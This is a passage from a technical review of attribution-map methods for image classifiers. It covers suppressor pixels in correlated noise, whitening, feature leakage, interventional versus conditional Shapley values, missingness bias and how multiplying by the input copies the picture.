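The first term grows with the object's width, but correlation shrinks it. The second comes from the two edges and doesn't depend on the width.

| Neighbour correlation | Squared detectability, 8 pixels | Weight on object, 8 pixels | Squared detectability, 20 pixels | Weight on object, 20 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.0 | 100% | 20.0 | 100% |
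| 0.5 | 4.0 | 75% | 8.0 | 86% |
| 0.9 | 9.9 | 51% | 10.5 | 53% |
| 0.99 | 99.5 | 50% | 99.6 | 50% |

As correlation increases, detection first gets harder and then much easier, while the map gets steadily worse. Detection is easier in correlated noise than in independent noise only if the object is narrower than 1/(1 − *ρ*) pixels, which is 10 pixels at a correlation of 0.9. The link Shi and colleagues found between accuracy and map quality can therefore hold or reverse for overlaid objects, depending on their width and the smoothness of the noise.

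Astronomers deal with the same effect when they look for small, bright sources against a smoothly varying sky. *A fast Bayesian approach to discrete object detection in astronomical datasets* (2008) compares two simulated backgrounds for a source with a radius of 3.4 pixels. The normalised signal-to-noise measure was about 23 when the background varied over distances much longer than the source's radius, and about 1.5 when it varied over distances similar to the radius. The share of independent noise also rose from 1 per cent in the first background to 20 per cent in the second, so the difference isn't due to scale alone.

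The blurred noise in *XAI-TRIS* is smoother than the noise in the row. In the row, the nearest outside pixel holds all the background's information about the edge, but with blurred noise a wider ring of pixels helps. The exact weights are also harder to learn. *Assessing the Impact of Deep Neural Network-Based Image Denoising* notes that when a covariance matrix is ill-conditioned (the noise hardly varies in some directions), computing the inverse in the formula becomes unstable. It describes a common remedy, which is to keep only the directions in which the noise varies most. Trained networks, too, probably only approximate the best weights, so their maps needn't have the row's sharp pairs of positive and negative weights.

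### Removing the correlation before training

If correlation between pixels causes the false importance, removing it before training should improve the maps. *The effect of whitening on explanation performance*, a study from February 2026 by the Berlin group, tested this on the 8 by 8 pixel images from *XAI-TRIS*. Whitening multiplies each image by a matrix *W* that makes the pixels uncorrelated and gives each a variance of 1:

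$$W\,\Sigma\,W^{\top} = I$$

Infinitely many matrices satisfy this condition. The study compared four of them and one related transform, using sixteen attribution methods:

- Sphering uses the inverse square root of the covariance matrix.
- Symmetric orthogonalisation uses the averages of the products of pixel values, which for centred data are the same as the covariances.
- Optimal signal preservation uses the correlation matrix.
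- Cholesky whitening goes through the pixels row by row and removes from each what the earlier ones predict, so the top-left pixel stays as it was.
- Partial regression removes from each pixel what all the others predict. Strictly speaking it isn't whitening, because the results can still be correlated.

Smoothing the noise lowered the average scores across all tasks and attribution methods. The first three transforms brought these averages almost back to their white-noise levels, on both precision and the earth mover's score. Cholesky whitening and partial regression helped less. The effect of whitening differed greatly between methods, with many improving and others not.

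The researchers trained a new network for each transform, so the maps before and after whitening explain different models. For linear classifiers, the difference between the models can be calculated. In the two-pixel example, partial regression replaces *x₁* with *x₁* − 1.01*x₂*. The best classifier makes the same subtraction, so a new classifier can give the second pixel no weight. Sphering only reduces the weight on the second pixel, from 1.01 to 0.39 times the weight on the first.

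Yet the transform and the new classifier together still subtract *x₂*, as the old classifier did. If a camera fault changed the raw value of *x₂*, the answer would change by as much as before. A map of the new classifier can't show the subtraction because whitening has moved it into the preprocessing. The map is better by the Berlin group's standard, but it gives less information to an engineer who wants to know which raw pixels matter.

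In the study's theoretical analysis, partial regression was the only transform that removed the suppressor. The researchers write that this won't hold with more than two pixels, but it does hold for the best linear classifier. In the row of pixels, partial regression subtracts from each pixel 0.497 times the sum of its two neighbours. Adding up the results for the eight object pixels gives the same classifier as before, up to a constant factor, so a map of the cleaned pixels puts all its weight on the object. The weak performance of partial regression on the images must have another cause. Three of the four tasks are non-linear, and blurred noise is so predictable that subtracting the prediction leaves very little. Small errors in the estimated covariances could swamp what remains.

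Sphering has the opposite problem, because in the row it spreads the object itself over the neighbouring pixels. Pixels outside the original outline then become associated with the label, so a map could mark them even under the Berlin group's rule. The study still counted only the original outline as correct. By that measure, 59 per cent of the best classifier's weight would fall on the object in the row, only slightly more than the 51 per cent without sphering. The near-complete recovery on the *XAI-TRIS* images is much greater than in the row, although blurred two-dimensional noise may behave differently.

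Easier training could explain part of that recovery. Whitening makes the images vary equally in all directions, so training leaves fewer weights near their random starting values. We would therefore expect whitening to improve the maps whether the false importance came from suppression or from weights that training had barely changed.

### Gradients where the object could have been

Attribution maps can mark irrelevant background even when there is no noise to subtract. Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021), in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, made images by stacking two blocks of 28 by 28 pixels in random order. One block contained a handwritten 0 or 1, which determined the class. The other, the null block, contained a square with lines through it, the same for both classes.

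Shah and colleagues trained a ResNet18 and a fully connected network, which classified 99.99 per cent of the test images correctly. Setting the null block to zero changed almost none of the classifications, yet gradient saliency highlighted both the null block and the digit. When they trained the same kinds of network on images with the digit always on top, saliency highlighted only the digit.

Feature leakage occurs when a gradient map highlights a null block, a part of the image that contains no digit. A network that has to read digits in two positions needs to respond to digit-like strokes in both, including the position that currently holds the null block. The gradient measures how the output would respond to small changes there, and adding the beginnings of a digit would change it. The map may be perfectly accurate as a derivative, but a user who takes it to show what produced this answer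 would wrongly conclude that the null block mattered.

Shah and colleagues also proved that leakage can be complete. In their simplified dataset, each input has *d* blocks, and the signal appears in one of the first *d*/2, chosen at random. They analysed a network with one infinitely wide hidden layer, which under certain conditions converges to a classifier that separates the classes by the widest possible margin. One such classifier has gradients of equal size on all of the first *d*/2 blocks and zero on the rest. With ten blocks, a fifth of the gradient falls on the block that contains the signal. A trained network with 10,000 hidden units showed the same gradient pattern and classified every test example correctly.

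In the simplest version of this dataset, the blocks without the signal are exactly zero, so multiplying the gradient by the pixel's value would correct the map, and integrated gradients with a zero baseline would give those blocks zero attribution. In the digit images, the null block isn't empty, and integrated gradients, layer-wise relevance propagation, guided backpropagation, SmoothGrad (which averages gradients over noisy copies of the image) and occlusion (a form of patch ablation) all also marked it. When the digit was always on top, none of these methods marked the null block.

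Occlusion measures changes in the network's score, which the null block may have affected even though it was irrelevant to the label and blacking out all of it hardly ever changed the answer. A score can change a good deal without changing which class wins. The patches were also small, 5 or 10 pixels wide, and covering part of the square may create shapes that covering all of it does not.

Leakage is a second reason, besides the search for the object's position, to expect importance on the background when a pasted object moves. But leakage can't have been complete in Shi and colleagues' images, because saliency located moving objects almost as well as centred ones. It couldn't have done so if the gradient were equally strong at all 37,249 positions. Weaker leakage, spread thinly over the image, would hardly affect their score, which depends only on the highest-ranked pixels.

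Convolutional networks do not treat the two blocks entirely alike, even though they apply the same filters everywhere. Shah and colleagues' networks trained only on images with the digit at the top were right just 55 per cent of the time when the digit was at the bottom. The researchers suggest that networks can detect an object's position from its distance to the image border, and every digit in these small images is close to a border.

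Leakage also depends on how the network was trained. Adversarial training adds small changes to the training images, chosen to mislead the network, so that it learns to resist them. Networks trained this way were no more accurate than the others, but their maps concentrated on the digit and left the null block nearly blank. Two equally accurate networks can therefore give very different maps of the same images.

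Stray gradients could also come from the random weights from which training starts. Shah and colleagues compared gradients before and after training on four collections of real images. The trained gradients were at least ten times larger and showed no correlation with the initial ones. This is some evidence against leftover weights as an explanation for the *XAI-TRIS* maps. But Shah and colleagues' standard setup included regularisation, which shrinks such weights, and none of the collections consisted of blurred noise.

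Photographs of real objects have no null block to check, so the researchers instead kept only the pixels with the largest gradients, set the rest to zero, and trained a new network on the result. They then did the same with the smallest-gradient pixels. On CIFAR-10 and a ten-class subset of ImageNet, when fewer than about 40 per cent of the pixels remained, networks trained on the smallest-gradient pixels did better than those trained on the largest. Leakage could explain this, since objects in photographs appear in different places, but so could any other fault that puts large gradients on uninformative pixels.

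### The experiment that could settle the matter

An experiment could test the overlay explanation by training a separate network on each of the four combinations of object (overlaid or pasted) and noise (independent or coherent). Earlier studies cover parts of this design. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* kept the signal fixed while smoothing the noise, but only for overlaid shapes, and Shi and colleagues changed the background only behind pasted objects.

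Contrast should be the same throughout, since Clark and colleagues found in *Feature salience* that visual prominence can affect maps more than suppression does. This is difficult because a clean object that covers the background is easier to see than one overlaid on it. One solution is to add the object to a patch of background in both versions. The overlaid version would use the patch already there, and the pasted version would use a patch from the same place in another image. The pixels inside the outline would then have exactly the same distribution in both versions, and only their relation to the surroundings would differ.

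For the eight-pixel object in the row, with a neighbour correlation of 0.9 for the coherent noise, the best linear classifier would give these results:

| Object and background | Accuracy | Gradient weight on object |
|---|---|---|
| Overlaid, independent noise | 92% | 100% |
| Pasted, independent noise | 92% | 100% |
| Overlaid, coherent noise | 94% | 51% |
| Pasted, coherent noise | 72% | 100% |

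With independent noise, the overlaid and pasted versions are statistically identical, so any difference between their maps would point to a mistake in the procedure or to chance. With coherent noise, pasting should make the network much less accurate and its map much better. Testing the network trained on overlaid images on pasted ones would also show whether it had learned to subtract the background, without using an attribution method. In the row, its accuracy would fall from 94 to 67 per cent, below that of a classifier that ignores the surroundings.

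If the signal is fixed, accuracy will differ between the versions. A second series of networks, with training stopped at the same accuracy, would show whether any difference in the maps is due to accuracy alone. The object should stay in one place in half of the runs and move in the other half, because moving it introduces leakage and means the network has to find it. Patch ablation would need several shifted grids, so that its score doesn't depend on whether one grid happens to line up with the object.

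If coherent noise worsened only the maps of overlaid objects, that would confirm the reconciliation. If it also worsened the maps of objects pasted in a fixed place, suppression could not be the reason, and leftover weights or visual prominence would become more likely explanations. If it improved the maps of those pasted objects, Shi and colleagues' result would hold for coherence itself, not just for the brightness and contrast of flower photographs.

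## What stands in for a removed region

Patch ablation and Shapley values can only replace pixels, never delete them, because an image network needs a value at every position. Lin, Covert and Lee (2023), in *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions*, describe the common replacements with one formula. If *S* is the set of visible pixels, the output on the partial image is

$$f(x_S) = \mathbb{E}_{q(x_{\bar S})}\big[f(x_S, x_{\bar S})\big]$$

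where the hidden pixels $x_{\bar S}$ come from a distribution *q*. With a fixed baseline, *q* always returns the same value, such as zero. Interventional draws copy the hidden pixels from another image in the dataset, whatever the visible pixels look like. Conditional draws come only from images that match the visible pixels. (Some papers call interventional draws marginal or off-manifold, and conditional draws observational or on-manifold.)

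In independent noise, the visible pixels carry no information about the hidden ones, so interventional and conditional draws have the same distribution. Sarpong and Commey note that the two agree only under independence. In a photograph they can differ a lot. If the hidden pixel lies in the middle of a white petal, a conditional draw will almost always be white, while an interventional draw may be dark green, taken from a leaf in another photograph.

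### Zeros and blurs on the two backgrounds

Another common choice is to replace a region with a blurred version of itself. This removes much less of a coherent background than of independent noise. Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 1 and the replacement is a Gaussian blur of 10 pixels. The blur averages out nearly all of the independent noise, so a typical pixel changes by 1.00. Smoothed noise like that in *XAI-TRIS* has already been blurred this way. A second blur leaves its broad blotches largely intact, and a typical pixel changes by only 0.41.

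If a linear network gave a pixel the same weight in both cases, ablation with a blur would score that pixel less than half as high on the smoothed background as on the other. A benchmark that rewards maps for leaving the background blank would count this as an improvement, although the network relies on the pixel just as much.

Setting a single pixel to zero is more visible in smoothed noise than in independent noise. Neighbouring pixels in smoothed noise typically differ by 0.07, so changing a pixel from 1 to 0 creates a step 14 times the usual size. In independent noise, neighbours typically differ by 1.41, so the same step doesn't stand out. A large block of zeros is conspicuous on both backgrounds because neither contains flat squares.

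### Holes as unfamiliar inputs

A network trained on whole photographs has never processed one with black squares, so its output may depend on the squares themselves. Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, call this effect missingness bias. They divided ImageNet photographs into patches of 16 by 16 pixels and recorded a ResNet-50's predictions as they blacked out more and more patches. The network increasingly predicted a few unrelated classes, such as maze, crossword puzzle and carton. For example, it classified a flatworm as a crossword puzzle when random patches were missing.

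Losing useful evidence can't explain most of this, because predictions changed quickly even when the researchers removed the least relevant patches first. Once a quarter of the image was black, the new predictions were mostly unrelated to the original ones. Jain and colleagues reached similar conclusions with other replacements for the removed patches, other patch sizes, and superpixels (irregular regions that follow the edges in an image).

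The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) points out that replacing pixels with a fixed value does not necessarily remove information, since a network can base its prediction on the pattern of replaced pixels. For example, blacking out a bird along its outline leaves its silhouette.

Missingness bias probably affects Shapley values more than patch ablation. In their patch ablation, Shi and colleagues removed only one of 49 patches at a time. If a black square lowers the output by the same amount wherever it lies, all 49 scores rise equally and their ranking doesn't change. A Shapley value gives equal weight to every possible number of visible features, so about three quarters of its weight falls on images with at least a quarter of the features hidden. *Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations* (2022) gives the example of a classifier that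 tends to label images with many random black pixels as "dog". The Shapley map of a dog photograph would then partly reflect the black pixels that the method added.

Jain and colleagues tested LIME, a close relative of Kernel SHAP, by making maps with eight different replacement colours and comparing the top-ranked patches for each pair of colours. For the ResNet-50, the maps agreed hardly more than random maps did. They then removed the top-ranked patches and counted how often the prediction changed. The network's own LIME map did no better on this test than a random map or a map made for a different network.

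Both problems largely disappeared with a vision transformer, which can run with some of its image tokens left out. Leaving out tokens requires no replacement colour, so the maps automatically agree across colours, and their agreement doesn't show that they are right. The second test is better evidence, because the transformer's own maps changed its predictions faster than the alternatives did. Retraining the ResNet-50 on images with half the patches missing also made its own maps stand out, but these maps explain the retrained network rather than the original.

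Medical scans have the same problem, although they vary less than ImageNet photographs. *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (Sridhar, Xue and Wong, 2026) describes a vision transformer that correctly found a tumour in a brain scan. Blacking out irrelevant patches changed its answer to "healthy", although the tumour was still visible. In a Shapley method, that change would count as evidence that the irrelevant patches had supported the diagnosis. Replacing patches with the average pixel value gave inconsistent results across the paper's datasets.

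One remedy for missingness bias leaves the network unchanged and corrects its output. If *z* is the list of class scores for a masked image, the corrected scores are *Wz* + *b*, with *W* and *b* chosen so that the corrected prediction matches the original prediction on the complete image as often as possible. With two classes, this requires fitting only six numbers. The correction often reduced missingness bias at least as much as retraining did. On the brain scans, it also improved the LIME and SHAP rankings: the top-ranked patches alone better preserved the original prediction. But images with the same class scores get the same correction, so it can undo a general shift towards predicting "healthy" but not a response to one particular pattern of masked patches.

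### Shapley values for two correlated pixels

The two-pixel example shows how much the replacement rule matters when the network's behaviour is fully known. The best linear classifier, *f* = 0.70*x₁* − 0.71*x₂*, uses the suppressor *x₂* to remove noise from the informative pixel *x₁*. For an image with *x₁* = 1.5 and *x₂* = 0.4, it outputs 0.77.

With interventional draws, a hidden pixel contributes nothing on average, because both pixels have a mean of zero. Revealing *x₂* therefore changes the average output by −0.71 × 0.4 = −0.28, whether *x₁* is visible or not. The Shapley value of *x₂* is −0.28 and that of *x₁* is 1.05. Ablation with zeros gives the same values, but only because the means are zero. If *x₂* had a mean of 0.5, interventional draws would give it a value of −0.71 × (0.4 − 0.5) = 0.07, whereas zero ablation would still give −0.28.

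Conditional draws require the average output for each set of visible pixels:

- With both pixels hidden, it is 0.
- With only *x₂* visible, the expected value of *x₁* is 1.01 × 0.4 = 0.40. The classifier subtracts exactly this much noise, so the average output is again 0.
- With only *x₁* visible, the label is almost certainly +1, and about 0.55 of the 1.5 is noise. The expected value of *x₂* is then 0.345, and the average output is 0.81.
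- With both pixels visible, the output is 0.77.

Revealing *x₂* first changes the average output by 0, and revealing it second changes it by −0.04. Its conditional Shapley value is the average of the two, −0.02, and *x₁* gets 0.79. In general,

$$\phi_2 = -\tfrac{1}{2}\cdot 0.71\,\big(x_2 - \mathbb{E}[x_2 \mid x_1]\big)$$

so the value is close to zero here because 0.4 is close to the expected 0.345. In the earlier image with *x₁* = −0.2 and *x₂* = −0.9, the expected value of *x₂* is 0.03, far from the actual one. Its conditional Shapley value is 0.33, about twice the 0.17 for *x₁*. Conditional draws therefore don't ensure that a suppressor pixel gets no importance.

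The result also depends on how accurately one knows the distribution. Chen and colleagues give a formula for linear models that assumes Gaussian inputs. Here *x₁* isn't Gaussian, because its values cluster around two centres, one for each label. Their formula would give *x₂* a value of 0.01 in the first image, but the exact value is −0.02.

Now suppose the model ignores *x₂* and outputs *x₁*. Interventional draws give *x₂* an attribution of exactly 0. With conditional draws, revealing *x₂* = 0.4 before *x₁* raises the expected value of *x₁* from 0 to 0.40, and revealing it after *x₁* changes nothing, so *x₂* gets the average of the two changes, 0.20.

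| Shapley value of *x₂* | Model subtracts *x₂*, first image | Model subtracts *x₂*, second image | Model ignores *x₂*, first image | Model ignores *x₂*, second image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interventional draws | −0.28 | 0.64 | 0 | 0 |
| Conditional draws | −0.02 | 0.33 | 0.20 | −0.46 |

Interventional values are faithful to both models, but they break the Berlin group's rule because they give importance to a pixel unrelated to the label. Conditional values are not faithful to the model that ignores *x₂*, and they also break the rule, although they come close to following it in the first image.

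### The dispute over conditional values

Researchers disagree about whether interventional or conditional values should count as the effect of removing a feature. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argue for interventional values. In their example, the model is *f* = *x₁*, and a second feature always equals the first. Each is 0 or 1 with equal probability. When both are 1, the output is ½ above its average, and conditional values assign half of that difference to the second feature, which the model doesn't read.

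Janzing and colleagues separate the true features of an object from the numbers that enter the computer. The true features may depend on each other in complicated ways, but only the numbers cause the output. Finding the effect of one number therefore means changing it and leaving the rest alone, which corresponds to interventional draws. Lundberg and Lee had defined SHAP with conditional draws and used interventional ones as an approximation. Janzing and colleagues think the approximation is conceptually right and the definition is wrong.

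They also compared interventional and conditional values on linear models, using simulated data and smartphone motion data, and found that interventional values were closer to the correct attributions. But they defined the correct attribution as a feature's weight times its distance from the mean, which Chen and colleagues show is exactly the interventional Shapley value of a linear model. The experiment therefore measures how far conditional values depart from that definition and can't show which definition is better.

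Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020), in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, defend conditional values. Interventional draws splice unrelated images together, and the network hasn't learned how to respond to the result. When the researchers combined some pixels of one handwritten digit with the remaining pixels of others, the resulting shapes resembled no digit. An attribution based on the network's output for such shapes may have little to do with how it classifies real digits.

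The test used artificial data in which the right answer was known. Each normal example had 20 noisy readings of a hidden switch that was either on or off. In the outliers, the first five readings showed the wrong position. An outlier detector made no mistakes, so a good explanation of an outlier should give those five readings the highest scores. Interventional values failed to do so for a quarter of the outliers when there was little noise and for two thirds when there was more. Conditional values failed far less often. The interventional values failed because splicing combined readings from different examples, which turned normal examples into outliers.

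Janzing and colleagues' argument suggests the reply that the detector really does respond that way to spliced readings. Again, whether that response matters depends on whether such inputs can occur, and ordinary faults don't fill half a photograph with pieces of another.

Two models can also agree on all realistic data but have different interventional values. Frye and colleagues trained a network to predict from census records whether a person earned more than $50,000, then adjusted it so that changing the entry for sex hardly affected its output. The original and adjusted networks agreed on 98.5 per cent of the records. The interventional importance of sex fell to zero, while its conditional importance stayed about the same. Both results are useful to an auditor. The first shows that the adjusted network doesn't rely on the entry for sex, and the second shows that its predictions still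 vary with sex through features such as occupation or marital status.

Lin and colleagues show that conditional values pay for this protection with less stability. If two models are close on realistic data, their conditional values are close too, whereas interventional values are only certain to be close if the models also agree on unrealistic inputs. But when the image changes slightly, conditional values can change more. For interventional draws, the output on a partial image changes no faster than *L*, the fastest rate at which the network's own output can change. For conditional draws, the limit is

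$$L + 2BM$$

where *B* is the largest possible size of the output and *M* limits how fast the distribution of hidden pixels changes with the visible ones. For independent pixels, *M* is 0. Their formula for Gaussian data gives an *M* of about 1 for two pixels with a correlation of 0.8, and about 5 for a correlation of 0.99. These are upper limits, so actual maps may be much more stable, but the guarantee is weakest on smooth backgrounds.

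Chen and colleagues use the model *f* = *x₁* + 2*x₂* + 3*x₃* to show how correlated features share credit. If the features are independent with a mean of zero, and all equal 1 in the input being explained, their interventional and conditional Shapley values are both 1, 2 and 3. If *x₂* and *x₃* have a correlation of 0.9, the interventional values stay the same, but the conditional values become 1, 2.45 and 2.55. In a smooth image, neighbouring pixels will also have similar conditional values, even if the network relies on only one of them.

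When the goal is to learn about the data, Chen and colleagues suggest training a model that spreads its weights over correlated features, then using interventional values. In their gene experiment, this approach found about as many of the true genes as conditional values did for a model that kept only a few genes from each correlated group. Training the model that spreads its weights took seconds, while preparing the conditional values took six hours.

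Defenders of conditional values use "true to the data" in a weaker sense than the Berlin group. Frye and colleagues show that averaging the output of a perfect model of the label over conditional draws gives the probability of the label given the visible features. In the two-pixel example, *x₂* alone leaves that probability at 50 per cent. But in the image with *x₁* = −0.2 and *x₂* = −0.9, adding *x₂* to *x₁* raises the probability of the correct label from 38 to 99 per cent. The conditional Shapley value of *x₂* is half of that increase, 0.31, while that of *x₁* is 0.19. A feature that has no association with the label on its own can therefore get most of the credit, even when the model is perfect.

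### Single pixels, patches and superpixels

Removing a single pixel from a coherent background removes little information, because its neighbours predict its value. In the row of pixels from the previous section, where neighbouring background pixels have a correlation of 0.9, the two adjacent pixels leave only 10 per cent of a hidden pixel's variance unexplained. If nine pixels in a row are missing, the visible pixels at either end leave 48 per cent of the middle pixel's variance unexplained. With 21 missing, this rises to 82 per cent.

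Ablating one pixel at a time with conditional draws will therefore give low scores throughout a smooth region, even if the network's output depends on that region. Zero ablation can have the same problem if the network averages over neighbouring pixels, since zeroing one of a hundred similar values hardly changes the average.

Hiding a whole patch removes the information its pixels share. If the two pixels in the example form one patch, its Shapley value is 0.77 with interventional draws, conditional draws or zeros, because all three rules give an average output of 0 when the whole patch is hidden. This removes the disagreement about *x₂*, but the attribution no longer shows which of the two pixels the classifier relied on.

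Patches have to be larger than the distance over which the background is correlated if they are to be largely uncorrelated with each other. In smoothed noise with a blur of 10 pixels, the centres of neighbouring 8-pixel-wide patches have a correlation of 0.85. The correlation falls to 0.08 for patches 32 pixels wide, but a 64-pixel image then contains only four patches. Even with patches this large, the pixels on either side of a border are almost identical. The grid also affects how well a map can locate an object, as the results for patch ablation on flower photographs showed.

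Superpixels fit objects better than squares because their borders follow visible edges, so they can separate an object from the background. This is useful if the network relies on only one of the two. But a network that subtracts noise uses an overlaid shape together with the background just outside it. A superpixel that follows the shape's outline puts these in separate groups, so the suppressor background can still get its own score.

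Conditional draws for real images require a second model. Frye and colleagues tried two kinds on handwritten digits. One generates plausible values for the hidden pixels, and the other predicts the classifier's average output directly from the visible ones. They measured the mean squared difference between the output estimated from a partial digit and the output for the complete digit. It was 0.045 for random splicing, 0.026 for the generated pixels and 0.012 for the direct prediction. Exact conditional averages minimise this error by definition, so the comparison shows which method approximates them best, but not whether conditional values are the right goal.

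The conditional maps also followed the pen strokes more clearly. A few visible pixels of a digit often reveal the rest, so with conditional draws much of the credit comes from images that are still mostly hidden. With random splicing, the classifier recognised a digit only once most of its pixels were in place. Clearer strokes make a map easier to read but don't prove it is more faithful.

Murphy and Shrestha (2026), in *Attribution via Distributional Paths for Information Revelation*, do not remove pixels. Their method, Reveal-IG, starts with pure random noise and gradually turns it into a slightly noisy version of the image, recording how each pixel's gradual appearance affects the network's average output. In their comparison with other gradient and path methods, on 1,000 ImageNet photographs and two networks, Reveal-IG came first or second on every measure. It led most clearly in distinguishing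 pixels that support the answer from pixels that count against it.

Reveal-IG treats the noise in each pixel as independent, however, so it ignores the image's coherence. In an area of 100 pixels with the same value, averaging reduces the standard deviation of the noise from 1 to 0.1. A network that averages can therefore recover the area's brightness while each individual pixel is still almost hidden. Coherent regions effectively appear earlier than fine detail, although the method reveals all pixels at the same rate.

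### Shapley values with a causal diagram

The version of Shapley values that Martin and Haufe applied to the breakfast example is called cc-Shapley (for "causal context"). An ordinary conditional Shapley value measures how much observing a feature changes the expected label when one has also observed the features in *S*. In cc-Shapley, an experimenter sets the features in *S* instead:

$$I_{do(S)}(X_j) = \mathbb{E}[Y \mid X_j, do(S)] - \mathbb{E}[Y \mid do(S)]$$

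Here *Y* is the label, and *do(S)* marks the features the experimenter sets. The method averages this quantity over all sets *S* with the usual Shapley weights. Martin and Haufe prove that a feature with no open path to the label in the causal diagram always gets zero attribution.

Janzing and colleagues' interventions change the numbers that enter a model, while Martin and Haufe's change the real quantities behind those numbers. This difference is why the suppressor *x₂* gets −0.28 from interventional Shapley values and zero from cc-Shapley. If *x₂* and the label both affect *x₁*, setting *x₁* removes the link between *x₂* and the label, as setting the glucose level did for breakfast and diabetes.

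A drawback of cc-Shapley is that its scores can fail to add up to the change in the prediction. In the image with *x₁* = −0.2 and *x₂* = −0.9, the two pixels together raise the probability of the correct label from 50 to 99 per cent. Ordinary conditional values divide this rise of 0.49 into 0.19 for *x₁* and 0.31 for *x₂*, apart from rounding. cc-Shapley still gives *x₁* 0.19 but gives *x₂* 0, so its scores add up to only 0.19.

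Martin and Haufe tested the idea on 3,000 random linear systems with eight features each. They compared the importance of one feature on its own with its importance once a second feature was known. When the second feature was mainly a common effect of the first feature and the label, observing the second feature usually changed the first feature's importance considerably, but setting it did not. They used an algorithm to infer the causal diagrams from the data, which was possible because the systems were linear and had non-Gaussian noise.

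In a simulated diabetes dataset, ordinary Shapley values made a high body mass index look protective, because body mass and diabetes both affect average blood sugar and current glucose. The cc-Shapley values associated it with greater risk, as expected. Another experiment used real measurements of eight proteins to predict the level of one from the others. For two proteins, cc-Shapley values matched each protein's own association with the target more closely than ordinary Shapley values did. This is weaker evidence, because a protein's own association isn't necessarily its correct importance.

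cc-Shapley is far from producing attribution maps for images. It needs two newly fitted models for each feature paired with each set of other features, and in an 8 by 8 pixel image each pixel has about nine billion billion such sets. A causal diagram also requires each variable to keep the same meaning, but a given pixel may show a petal in one photograph and the sky in the next. Finally, the method explains how the features relate to the label, not how a particular trained network uses them.

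### Regions that help in one context and harm in another

A region can raise a network's score when most of the image is hidden but lower it when the rest of the image is visible. A Shapley value averages over both cases, so it may be positive. In *Seeing Through Distractions*, Nagarajan, Yamauchi and Kera (2026) call a region a contextual distractor if adding it to the rest of the image lowers the score for the class in question. They propose using the least core, another rule from game theory, to divide the credit.

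Let *v(S)* be the network's score when only the regions in *S* are visible, and let *a(S)* be their total attribution. The least core finds attributions that add up to the score for the complete image and satisfy

$$a(S) \ge v(S) - \varepsilon \quad \text{for every set } S$$

with the smallest possible *ε*. No group of regions may receive much less than the score it achieves alone. If the object scores higher without the distractor, this condition reserves most of the credit for the object.

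For example, suppose an image consists of a distractor and an object split into two halves. Either half scores 4 alone and 6 with the distractor, both halves together score 9, the distractor alone scores 2, and the complete image scores 8. The distractor raises the score by 2 when added to an empty image or to either half, and lowers it by 1 when added to the whole object, so its Shapley value is 1. The smallest possible *ε* is 5/3, and the least core gives the distractor 0.67 and each half 3.67.

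Nagarajan and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 to recognise dogs, cats and birds, with a red marker on every dog image, 30 per cent of the cat images and none of the bird images. The marker tended to raise the cat score when little of the cat was visible and to lower it when most of the cat was visible. For most of the 100 cat images they examined, the marker's Shapley value was higher than its least-core value.

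Similar cases occur in ImageNet photographs, with 354 found for a ResNet-50 and 108 for a vision transformer. In a photograph of a stove, adding the fire to a partly masked image lowered the stove score from 9.00 to 7.80. The fire still received a Shapley value of 3.60, compared with 0.85 under the least core. In a photograph of a flagpole, adding the flag lowered the score from 9.87 to 7.05, but the flag received a Shapley value of 3.76 and a least core value of 1.77. These cases were selected because the region raised the score in weak contexts and lowered it in strong ones, so they don't show how common the pattern is.

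Unlike a background that the network ignores, the fire and the flag affect its output. Giving them a lower score does not make a map more faithful, since the fire does raise the stove score when little else is visible. But in those images a fixed baseline value covers most of the photograph, and missingness bias can be severe. Repeating the comparison with a transformer that leaves out tokens, or with conditional draws in place of the removed regions, would show how much of the fire's Shapley value comes from the fire and how much from the masking.

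## Whether maps follow information or visual prominence

An attribution map can give a region a high score because it is bright or sharply outlined, regardless of how much the network uses it. Prominence and relevance are hard to separate in ordinary photographs because the object that determines the label is often also the most eye-catching. Several common methods incorporate the input image directly into the map, so they falsely mark recognisable shapes in a coherent background as important.

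### How multiplication copies the picture

Gradient-times-input and integrated gradients with a zero baseline both multiply each pixel's value by a gradient. The first uses the gradient at the image itself, and the second uses the average gradient along the path from black to the image. If the average gradient is 0.01 at two background pixels with brightness 0.8 and 0.1, they score 0.008 and 0.001, an eightfold difference that comes entirely from their brightness. In independent noise the bright pixels are scattered, so the map looks speckled, while in a photograph they form shapes such as a petal or a window, which then appear in the map.

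*Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) reports that the two methods give identical maps if scaling the image always scales the output by the same factor. The gradient is then the same along the whole path from black to the image. Networks that use only ReLUs and have no constant (bias) terms behave this way. For these networks, DeepLIFT and one version of LRP also reduce to the same product, so agreement among the four methods is not four independent pieces of evidence.

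In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested how much of a map comes from the network by replacing a trained network's weights with random ones, one block of layers at a time, starting from the output. In the integrated gradients and gradient-times-input maps of a photographed bird, the bird was still recognisable after several blocks had been randomised. The rank correlation with the original map fell to zero almost immediately because the signs of the scores changed, but their absolute values stayed similar. Gradient saliency, which doesn't multiply by the input, changed substantially. In another test, they trained networks on shuffled labels, which a network can only memorise, and the maps of handwritten digits still showed the digits.

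Signed and absolute scores differ because the gradients are multiplied by the pixel values. If the gradients are random and unrelated to the picture, these products average out to zero, but their absolute values have an average proportional to the pixel's brightness. An absolute-valued map of a random network therefore looks like the original picture with speckle noise. *XAI-TRIS* scored absolute values, as many benchmarks do.

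Multiplying by the input can be justified, since in a linear model weight times brightness is exactly what the pixel adds to the output compared with black. But a reader who wants to know which pixels matter to the classification may not care about that comparison. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (2020) gives the example of a killer whale whose black parts get no importance with a black baseline, although they are part of the animal. A baseline of any other constant colour has the same problem with pixels of that colour.

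Expected gradients average over baselines from the dataset, so they don't force one particular pixel value to be unimportant, as *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors* (2019) points out. In a linear model, though, averaging only replaces the distance from black with the distance from the average. If the average brightness is 0.45, the two pixels above score 0.0035 and −0.0035. The dark pixel now counts as much as the bright one, and a pixel of average brightness scores zero.

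### Noise in plain gradients

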